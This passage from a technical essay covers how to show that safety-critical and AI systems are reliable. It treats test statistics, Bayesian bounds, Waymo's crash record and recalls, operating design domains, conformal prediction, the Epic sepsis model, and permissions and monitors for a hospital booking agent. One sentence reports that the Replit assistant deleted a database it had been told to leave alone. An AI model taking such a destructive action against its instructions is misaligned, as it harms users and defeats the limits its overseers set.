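Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a system has run without failure. If the observer started with no opinion about the failure rate and has seen t₀ failure-free hours, they should put the chance of another t failure-free hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify only even odds that the next thousand will also be failure-free. For even odds on a billion hours, the observer needs a billion failure-free hours or a strong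 reason to have expected such reliability beforehand.

They looked for such a reason and found none strong enough. A developer's record helps only modestly. If all ten previous projects met the target, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the next one will is 11/12, or 92 per cent, and that assumes someone managed to confirm the ten successes. Mathematical proofs of correctness apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

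The arithmetic in both papers still holds. A system can be reliable to one failure in a billion hours, but its makers cannot show this from test results before it goes into service. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at its highest integrity level, yet, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, it also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software was better than one failure in 10,000 demands, a level that 30,000 tests without a failure can support. Engineers had to design the plant so that it did not need more reliable software.

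*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) requires a thorough understanding of how the critical components work internally for claims of higher reliability. That understanding is rarely possible with trained models, so the 1993 argument is a bigger obstacle for them than for the conventional software it was written about.

### Getting by with fewer tests

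Knowledge from before the test can shorten it. In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, a statement of how probable each possible failure rate is, and updates it as results come in. A prior chosen for convenience can introduce unjustified optimism. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only part of a prior, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most one in 100,000", and assumes the worst about everything else.

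Suppose the claim to be supported is a failure rate of at most p, and the assessor has prior confidence θ in a better rate, ε. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε if the assessor is right and just above p if the assessor is wrong. After n clean demands, confidence in the claim is at least:

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With p at one in 10,000, ε at one in 100,000 and θ at 90 per cent, confidence reaches 95 per cent after about 8,300 clean demands, instead of the 30,000 required by the rule of three. With θ at 50 per cent, it takes 32,700, slightly more than under that rule. The saving comes entirely from the prior belief, so the assessor needs evidence for that belief, such as the record of very similar systems.

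The method is more useful for estimating the chance that the next demand fails. An assessor may be 99 per cent sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, but unable to rule out that it fails every time. The chance of failure on the next demand could be about 1 per cent. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst case drops to about 1.4 in 100,000, because a system that failed often would very likely have failed at least once by then.

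*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applied conservative Bayesian inference to driverless cars and found it useful for some ranges of required reliability, but other targets were still too high to verify. Under the formula, an assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that a system fails no more than once in ten billion hours still needs 830 million hours without failure to be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than once in a billion. The study also warns against extrapolating the trend in disengagements, the occasions when a human driver takes over.

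Accelerated testing works for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that receives one input a day could reach their target in about 16 months if it were tested at ten inputs a second. A flight-control program already handles at least ten inputs a second in normal use, so testing it at that speed saves no time. The tester also has to check every output, which may take longer than producing it.

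Simulation uses artificial inputs, so its results depend on how accurately it models the world. *TeraSim* (2025) used a traffic simulator to run the open-source driving software Autoware Universe through about 6,000 test episodes. The software crashed 0.00416 times per mile, about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The simulator gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, so the test measured how well it planned around them, not its ability to detect them. A simulated crash rate this high is useful because it exposes faults with little effort, but a very low rate would be harder to trust because the rare events that matter most are also the hardest to model.

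Rare-event sampling concentrates the tests on dangerous situations and then corrects for how seldom they occur. Suppose a car can fail only when a pedestrian steps out in the dark, which happens on one trip in 10,000. In ordinary driving, a tester would need 3 million trips without a failure to support a failure rate of at most one in a million. In a simulator, 300 trials of that situation without a failure support a failure rate of at most 1 per cent when it occurs, which is one in a million over all trips. This holds only if the tester knows how common the situation is and the car does not fail in any other.

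More elaborate methods search for dangerous situations automatically, moving in steps from normal driving through near misses to crashes. If there are six steps, each with a one in ten chance of following the last, the chance of a crash is one in a million. One such method is neural bridge sampling. Its developers argue that it lets a company show it has tested a system rigorously while keeping its model secret, VentureBeat reported.

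Formal verification proves a property for every input in a range without running tests. For example, suppose a toy network sets a car's braking force to max(0, 2s − d), where s is the speed and d is the distance to an obstacle, both scaled from 0 to 1. Whenever s is at least 0.8 and d is at most 0.5, the force is at least 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. This bound covers infinitely many inputs, and programs can compute similar bounds through the layers of a real network. As the network grows, the bounds become looser or the computation slower, so the strongest results are for small networks.

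The proof also needs a property that engineers can state mathematically, which rules out "recognise every pedestrian". For an image classifier, they usually prove that small changes to the pixels don't change the answer, but the original answer may be wrong. The toy network's guarantee is also useless if a dirty sensor reports the wrong distance.

### Driverless cars as a test case

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the rule of three to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If there were one death, the fleet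 would have to drive about 435 million miles.

Ten years later, Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has almost reached that distance. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so the fleet added about 100 million miles in six months.

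Kalra and Paddock were right that a developer could not collect this evidence before launch. Waymo collected it by carrying passengers, and people on the road bore the risk in the meantime. The company uses the crash record as a check after the fact and decides whether to release each version based on a separate safety case.

Waymo counts its crashes from the reports that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, requires of companies running automated vehicles. It compares them with a human benchmark drawn from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes on the assumption that 32 per cent are not reported to the police. It makes no such correction for crashes that caused serious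 injuries or in which an airbag deployed.

| Crashes in 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The ranges come from the exact Poisson method, a standard way to put limits on a rate estimated from a small count. They are widest for serious injuries because that count is only three crashes. A larger human sample would hardly narrow them, since the human figures already cover billions of miles. The calculation takes the human benchmark as exact, so the ranges leave out errors in it, such as a wrong estimate of unreported crashes.

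The benefit varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

**Deaths.** The same record is much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the average American rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even a record of none would barely distinguish Waymo from an average driver. Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in that count were fatal. If all three were, the upper limit would be about 2.9 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The national average is also only a rough comparison, since it includes freeways and rural roads.

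Waymo's other evidence on deaths comes from simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot reveal new ways in which a driverless car might kill someone. For example, in 2023 a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, which few human drivers would do.

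### What independent researchers found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They first reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, then excluded those on private land, those with the automation switched off and those that were not crashes. They judged 22 per cent of the remaining 736 to be possibly worth reporting to the police.

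Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. The cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91 per cent less often than people did, but other drivers ran into them only 40 per cent less often.

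The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, though its figure covers different years and kinds of crash. The benchmark probably matters too. Waymo compares its cars with people driving in the same busy districts, whereas IIHS used the whole urban area, where driving is easier on average. Both studies favour Waymo, but the size of its advantage depends on such choices.

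IIHS found no fatal crashes in any company's reports for those years. For Waymo's 50 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper limit of six fatal crashes per 100 million miles, more than five times the average death rate for human driving.

Both comparisons have other limits. Neither covers freeways, where 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen, and driverless cars often travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted. Waymo replies that its count includes injuries to people outside the car, and that crashes in which an airbag deployed, which do not depend on passengers, fell by a similar amount. That is a good answer to the point about empty cars, but it doesn't address the lack of freeway data.

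The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a system could beat it and still be less safe than a sober driver in a new car. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo included a separate comparison with recent models, but did not exclude drunk drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent-model human-driven cars, and 92 per cent fewer than all human-driven cars.

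*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that the insurers' trade association NAMIC is still asking for credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of losses. Other companies don't even have a crash rate, because federal rules require them to report crashes but not miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files reports, but without mileage it can compare only the types of crash, not how often they happen.

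Waymo's record is therefore good evidence of fewer injuries on the streets where it drives, but it falls far short of aviation's standard of proof. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 271 million miles take about 14 million hours. That is less than 0.5 per cent of the 3 billion failure-free hours needed to support a claim of one failure per billion hours.

### Assumptions behind the number

Any failure rate estimated from testing or operation is valid only if the trials resemble real use, someone recognises the failures, and the system does not change.

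Waymo's first 271 million miles included almost no snow, so they were not much like winter driving in Denver, where Waymo was preparing a driverless service in July 2026. The trials also have to be independent. Suppose a hospital tests a language model by having it summarise 100 patient records 30 times each, and finds no mistakes. If the model tends to fail on particular records, as Agent A failed on particular prescriptions, the test is closer to 100 independent trials than 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

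A collision is easy to recognise as a failure, but Yarin and Anand (2026) argue in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can endanger a passenger without one, so even a perfect crash count misses some harm. The problem is greater for a language model that summarises plant data, because a reader may never notice that a pressure reading is missing. If reviewers catch only half of all failures, n trials with no observed failures give an upper limit of 6/n on the failure rate, not 3/n. More testing will not reveal a kind of failure that reviewers cannot recognise.

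The assumption that the system does not change is the hardest for AI to meet, because developers update their models often. Waymo's 271 million miles were driven on many software releases. The company argues that analyzing each release separately would leave too little data, and that researchers have long pooled different versions of safety technology in the same way. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's effect so far, but the average could hide a newer release that is worse.

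### What an update does to the evidence

Strictly speaking, an updated system is a new system with no track record. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. The only way they see to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure. They also cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where a fix is as likely to do harm as good.

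In practice, the old evidence keeps some of its value if there is good reason to think that the update made nothing worse. But any doubt about the update adds to the doubt about the old version. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that the old version met its target, and 90 per cent sure that the update did no harm, can be only 85 per cent sure in the worst case that the new version meets it. For conventional software, engineers can sometimes justify the 90 per cent by showing that a change affects only one isolated part. That figure is much harder to defend for a trained model, because retraining can affect any part of its behaviour.

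How quickly new operating data can replace the old depends on the claim. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles. If a new release drove 14 million miles without such a crash, the rule of three would show that its rate was lower. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so this could take only a few weeks. But showing that the release was at least as safe as Waymo's own average to date would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash, and by then the company would probably have replaced the release.

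A deployer with a smaller system can store its test cases and rerun them after each update, which takes little effort and catches many new faults. But once developers have used the failures to improve the model, good results on the same cases no longer show how it will do on others. A hospital that claims a failure rate of one in 1,000 because its system handled 3,000 test cases without a failure needs a fresh set for the new version, or at least a set that the developers have never seen.

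## Operating limits: the conditions under which the evidence holds

A system's operating limits are the conditions in which its developers intend it to work and for which there is evidence that it does. If a hospital takes all 3,000 of its fresh test cases from adult wards, it learns little about how the system will perform on children. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, expects an applicant to show that an AI system works safely "within its declared operational domain".

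### Designed for, tested in, met in use

Suppose a company designs a driverless shuttle for rain of up to 10 mm an hour, but the heaviest rain during its tests is 4 mm an hour. The company has evidence of how the shuttle performs in rain up to 4 mm an hour. Between 4 and 10 mm, it has only a design intention. If a storm then brings 15 mm an hour, the shuttle is running outside the conditions it was designed for. If the company writes in its brochure only that the shuttle "operates in rain", readers can't distinguish these three ranges.

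ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), an international standard for automated road vehicles, distinguishes three sets of operating conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive safely. The target operational domain is the set of conditions where it will be used, and the current operational domain is the set around it at a given moment. ISO accepts that no practical ODD will list everything a vehicle may meet, so the vehicle also needs a safe way to respond when it leaves the ODD.

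ISO treats testing separately. Developers have to compare their test scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the tests cover. They should also test outside the ODD to check that the system will not switch on where it shouldn't.

### How an operational design domain is written

ISO sorts conditions into three groups: scenery, which stays in place; the environment, such as weather, light and radio connections; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. Each statement about a condition includes it, excludes it, or makes it depend on another condition. Boundaries should be objective, so "10 mm of rain an hour" is better than "heavy rain".

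Werner, Christensen and colleagues adapted this format for aircraft in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025). They applied it to PYCASX, an experimental system that warns pilots of a coming collision and uses neural networks to compress very large tables of advice. The table below gives part of their specification next to one for the shuttle, with invented values.

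| Heading | Driverless shuttle (invented) | PYCASX |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Include mapped streets with limits up to 30 mph. Exclude roadworks. | Include class C airspace from 10,000 to 66,000 feet. Exclude terrain and structures. |
| Environment | Include rain up to 10 mm an hour. Exclude snow and standing water. | Include GPS and position broadcasts with a range of at least 20 nautical miles. Exclude adverse weather. |
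| Dynamic elements | Include cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Include own speed up to 25 mph, or 15 mph if rain exceeds 4 mm an hour. | Include aeroplanes at up to 600 knots, climbing or descending at up to 5,000 feet a minute. At most 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. |

"Adverse weather" is not an objective boundary, since two pilots could disagree about whether a cloudy afternoon counts. In this format, Werner and colleagues also treat any condition missing from the list as one that does not affect the system, and developers have to check this assumption later.

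EASA's terms differ slightly from ISO's: it calls the limits of the whole system the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the limits of the machine-learning part inside it. For that part, developers have to record each parameter's range and how often each value occurs. A set of flight data may run from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but if nearly all the flights were at 35,000 feet, a good average result on it is weak evidence of performance at 12,000 feet.

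### Deriving the limits from data

Such a table allows any combination of the values it includes. PYCASX's limits therefore cover an aeroplane at 66,000 feet with an airspeed of zero, which cannot happen. Experts can add rules for combinations, but they may not know all the rules needed.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, work in the other direction and draw the limits around conditions that a system has already met. Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are values such as altitude and speed. The method puts a bell-shaped curve on every point, so that a new condition x has an affinity to record i of

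αᵢ(x) = e^(−d²/2)

where d is the distance between them, divided by the width of the curve. Records with close neighbours get wide curves that bridge the gaps between them. An isolated record gets a narrow one, because it is evidence only about its immediate surroundings. The total affinity is

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

so a condition with an affinity of 0.6 to one record, 0.5 to another and zero to the rest scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If engineers know of conditions that lie outside the limits, the software shrinks the nearest curves until those conditions score close to zero. A condition counts as inside the limits if its score reaches a threshold, which the software sets from records held back for the purpose.

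The team first tested the method on artificial domains of known shape, including rings, bananas and pairs of blobs, in up to twelve dimensions. They then used simplified versions of ACAS X, the next generation of aircraft collision avoidance, with 622,110 records for the vertical part and 385,925 for the horizontal part. On a million test points, more than 99 per cent of those the method accepted were inside the known limits.

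In a further test, the team declared one region of the vertical system's data off limits. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the remaining records, wrongly included 55 per cent of the points from that region. The new method included 4 per cent, and about half a per cent when given examples from the region.

The derived limits show where data are plentiful, which may not be where the system is safe. If a fleet of cars had often driven past stopped school buses, those moments would fall within the limits even though passing the buses is dangerous. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that they have not tested the method under distribution shift or with mislabelled records.

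### Noticing that a system has left its limits

The simplest detector is a range check. If the shuttle's rain gauge reads 12 mm an hour and the limit is 10, the shuttle pulls over. Range checks need little computation and are easy to verify, but they work only for conditions that someone has listed and a sensor can measure. They can't detect that a camera image differs from the training images, for example, because no sensor measures that difference.

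Out-of-distribution detection is meant to fill that gap. The software scores how far each input lies from the training data, for example by its distance to the nearest training examples, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Christensen and colleagues' affinity can serve this purpose, and because it falls gradually, an operator can set a warning zone before the hard limit.

These alarms are hard to use when the events they detect are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is outside the limits, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of normal inputs. In 100,000 inputs it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. A model may also handle an unusual input correctly and fail on one that looks ordinary.

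A system can also decline to answer when its confidence is low. Suppose a model reads 1,000 X-rays and makes 50 mistakes, 40 of them in the 200 readings where its confidence is lowest. If a radiologist takes those 200, the model's error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1.25 per cent (10 mistakes in 800). If the model's confidence were unrelated to its mistakes, the error rate would stay at 5 per cent.

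A model's confidence score is least dependable on unfamiliar inputs, where a deployer needs it most. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that a common type of neural network assigns almost full confidence to its answer when an input is far enough from its training data. A confidence threshold therefore cannot replace a check on whether the input resembles that data.

### Conformal prediction

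Conformal prediction turns a model's confidence into a statistical guarantee. The software gives a set of possible answers, sized so that the true answer is in the set with a chosen probability. For a 90 per cent guarantee on a model that sorts X-rays into healthy, pneumonia and tumour, the procedure is:

1. Collect n cases with known answers that the model did not train on. Here n is 19, to keep the arithmetic short.
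2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Rank the scores from low to high and find the one in place (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Here that is 20 × 0.9 = 18. Say the 18th score is 0.72.
4. For a new X-ray, include every answer that scores 0.72 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.28.

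If the model gives a new X-ray 55 per cent for pneumonia, 35 per cent for tumour and 10 per cent for healthy, the set is {pneumonia, tumour}, and a doctor has to decide between them. If it gives pneumonia 90 per cent, the set contains only pneumonia. A hospital could let the system report on its own when the set contains one answer and send all other X-rays to a radiologist.

If the new case comes from the same source as the 19, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking of all 20. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90 per cent, chance of falling in the lowest 18 places, and whenever it does, the set includes the true answer. This guarantee holds for any model, though a bad model gives large and unhelpful sets. The formal condition for it is exchangeability, which means that every order of the cases is equally probable.

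A stricter guarantee needs more cases. To guarantee at most one miss in 10,000, the hospital needs at least 9,999 cases. With fewer, the rule in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the set has to contain every possible answer. When there are few cases, it also matters which ones are chosen. With 19 cases, one hospital in 20 would by chance get a threshold that captures the true answer less than about 77 per cent of the time. With 1,000 cases, the 77 per cent would rise to about 88 per cent.

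The guaranteed 90 per cent is an average over all patients. Suppose nine patients in ten are adults, for whom the set contains the correct answer 95 per cent of the time, and one in ten is a child, for whom the figure is 45 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90 per cent, even though the set misses the correct answer for most children. The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases that the system handles alone. If the system gives a single answer for 600 patients in 1,000, all 100 permitted misses could be among those 600, an error rate of about 17 per cent.

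Now the hospital opens a children's clinic, and half its patients are children. The average drops to 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 45 = 70 per cent, even though the model hasn't changed. The guarantee no longer holds because the new cases don't come from the same source as the old ones.

In the ACAS X experiment, Christensen and colleagues used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should wrongly exclude at most 10 per cent of valid conditions. This guarantee applied only to conditions distributed like the records. Their test points were spread more widely, and the method excluded 41 per cent of the valid ones for the vertical system and 54 per cent for the horizontal one. These errors were cautious, but a shift in distribution can just as easily make a system accept conditions it should exclude.

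Calibrating separately for adults and children solves the problem in the X-ray example if the hospital has enough cases of each, but the hospital can't calibrate separately for every combination of age, illness and scanner. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2021 that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual case without further assumptions about the data. A hospital can, however, label a sample of recent cases every month and count how often the sets contained the correct answer.

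### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sold a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Epic had developed the model on data from three health systems and reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve measures how well the model distinguishes patients with sepsis from those without it, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

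In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, where they found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67 per cent. It raised an alert on 18 per cent of all stays, and about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

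Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before they use it. Tuning the alert threshold would have let the hospital trade missed cases for false alarms, but the area under the curve would still have been 0.63 because it does not depend on the threshold. Part of the gap arose because Epic had defined sepsis partly by billing codes, while the Michigan team used clinical criteria.

The model's score also depended on when it made its predictions. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, retested the original model. It scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 on those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 on those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent skill came from data that doctors create once they already suspect an infection.

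STAT News reported that Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. The results for the original version do not carry over to the new one, but they suggest that the operating limits of any medical predictor should include the definition of the outcome and when staff will read the score. Range checks would not have raised an alarm in Michigan, since the patients' temperatures and blood pressures were all possible values.

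### Waymo's school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars in Austin, Texas, began to stop and then drive on while children were still boarding. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, traces this to a software release of 20 August. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what others would do, and the software began to classify a waiting Waymo car as an obstruction to the bus.

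Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. But the violations continued, and by late January Austin's school district had documented 23, according to Education Week (2026). In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after it. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, so the count alone does not prove that the fix achieved nothing.

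One later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigator, describes how an empty Waymo stopped for a bus on the clear, dry morning of 12 January. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

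A school bus on a dry city street in daylight was within the conditions that Waymo's cars should handle, so a check on operating limits would not have stopped the cars. Operating limits show where the evidence applies, but a system can still fail within them. The list of conditions also has to name a software version, because the August release changed the software while the buses stayed the same.

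Operating limits can still reduce harm while engineers look for a fix. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads at the start and end of the school day, a limit based only on the time of day. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it would comply, and the district was still making the request in January.

Waymo did narrow its operating limits in response to other faults. NHTSA reported that Waymo found its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads and had tightened its weather restrictions by April 2026 while it worked on a permanent remedy. NHTSA also reported that Waymo restricted freeway driving because its cars might enter closed construction zones at speed.

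Both problems recurred. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, published on 17 November 2026, describes a halt that followed new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. A day later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service in heavy rain. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, yet one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. An operating limit on floodwater helps only if a person or system detects the flood before the car enters it.

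### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But in some cases a car first asks a remote worker for confirmation. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo then told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves.

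A single car at a dark junction was within the operating limits, but those limits didn't include how many cars would need help at the same time. If remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting. Tests of one car at a time would never show this, however many junctions they covered. The same problem can arise in a hospital if a model that normally sends a fifth of its X-rays to a radiologist sends all of them after a scanner fault.

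Fortune (2025) noted in its report on the power cut that self-driving cars generally stop when they are unsure. One stopped car is usually a minor nuisance, but a few hundred can block the streets that fire engines need. Waymo responded with an update that lets its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". Fewer requests should mean shorter queues, but also fewer human checks. After Waymo cars were involved in another gridlock on 4 July 2026, the city's mayor asked for state rules on driverless cars in emergencies and at major events (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

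### An agent that accepts any text

A language-model agent has no natural operating limit comparable to a maximum rainfall. It accepts any text, and its training data are so broad that few requests differ noticeably from them. A request in familiar wording may also involve an unfamiliar task. For example, "Please move my appointment" is an ordinary sentence, but the agent may never have handled a patient whose appointment depends on a blood test the day before.

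The deployer therefore has to set the limits around the agent, by task, tools and permissions. An invented specification for an agent that books hospital appointments might look like this:

| Limit | Setting | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Book, move or cancel outpatient appointments; pass medical questions to a nurse | A filter that sorts incoming requests |
| Data | Calendar and contact details of the logged-in patient only | Database access rules |
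| Tools | Calendar and standard text messages; no web browser or email | The list of tools the software offers |
| Permissions | Book freely; cancel only after the patient confirms; never move an urgent cancer referral | The calendar software |
| Volume | At most five changes per patient per day and 200 per hour in total | A counter |

The limits in the last four rows work like range checks, because ordinary software can enforce them whatever the model writes. An instruction in the agent's prompt doesn't offer that protection. The Replit assistant, for example, deleted a database it had been told to leave alone. The limit in the first row is weaker because the filter has to interpret language and will sometimes let a medical question through, so the hospital needs a failure rate for the filter too.

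Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its work correct. This agent could obey every permission in the table and still book a patient into the wrong clinic. The hospital has to test it on realistic requests to find out how often that happens, and then keep checking that real requests still resemble the ones it tested.

Conformal prediction is of some use here. It works directly when the agent chooses from a list, such as a list of 40 clinics. The hospital could have a clerk handle every request whose prediction set contains more than one clinic. Free text is harder because nobody can list all the possible replies.

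New tools widen an AI system's operating conditions as much as new weather does for a car. If the hospital lets the agent read medical notes, the agent may disclose their contents in response to a request it used to refuse, and the earlier tests could not have revealed this.

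## What human supervision and automatic checks add

The hospital's booking agent will sometimes make mistakes that its permissions allow, so the hospital may add a second check, such as a clerk who approves each change. A second check can justify relying on an imperfect AI system if it catches enough of the failures that would do serious harm:

chance of an uncaught failure = chance that the AI fails × chance that the check misses the failure, given that the AI has failed

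Suppose an AI system misreads one prescription in 100, and so does the pharmacist who reads each one after it. If their mistakes are independent, the pharmacist misses one in 100 of the AI's mistakes, and one prescription in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01) results in a patient getting the wrong dose.

As with the tank's shut-off valve, dividing the tolerable rate by the failure rate gives the largest share of failures the check may miss. If the AI gets one dose in 100 wrong and the hospital will tolerate one wrong dose in 5,000 prescriptions, the pharmacist may miss at most one in 50 of the AI's mistakes. HSE's typical plant operator, who fails on one demand in ten, would not be reliable enough.

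### Failures that both checks share

Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 prescriptions are handwritten, and that the AI and the pharmacist each misread a random half of those and none of the printed ones. Each makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 prescriptions, but the pharmacist catches only 50 per cent of the AI's mistakes, so 50 wrong doses reach patients. If their mistakes were spread independently across all prescriptions, the pharmacist would catch 99 per cent, and one wrong dose would reach a patient.

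In general, let a be the chance that the AI fails on a particular case and c the chance that the check misses it. Averaged over all cases,

average of (a × c) = average of a × average of c + covariance of a and c

The covariance measures how far the two chances of failure rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.0049, which is 49 times the chance that both would fail if they were independent (0.0001). If the check is strongest where the AI is weakest, the covariance is negative, and the pair does better than it would if the failures were independent. A scanner that compares the barcode on the drug packet with the doctor's electronic order may therefore add more protection than another reader of the same handwriting, even if the scanner makes more mistakes overall.

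The pharmacist's own error rate is 1 per cent in both examples, so measuring it would not reveal the problem. The hospital has to find out how many of the AI's actual mistakes the pharmacist catches. By the rule of three, showing that the pharmacist misses at most one in 50 requires the pharmacist to catch about 150 AI mistakes in a row, which would take about 15,000 prescriptions. Planting errors is quicker, but the result is valid only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

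### Interlocks, monitors and fallbacks

An interlock prevents an action unless a condition holds. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Adelard's examples are geofencing, which uses a vehicle's location to keep it inside a permitted area, and interlocks on the valves of a cooling system. Both work regardless of what the AI component outputs.

A runtime monitor is a separate mechanism that checks a system during operation and can block an action or trigger a fallback. Adelard describes three kinds:

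| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Whether the inputs are within the operating limits | Detecting unfamiliar images or text usually takes another learned model |
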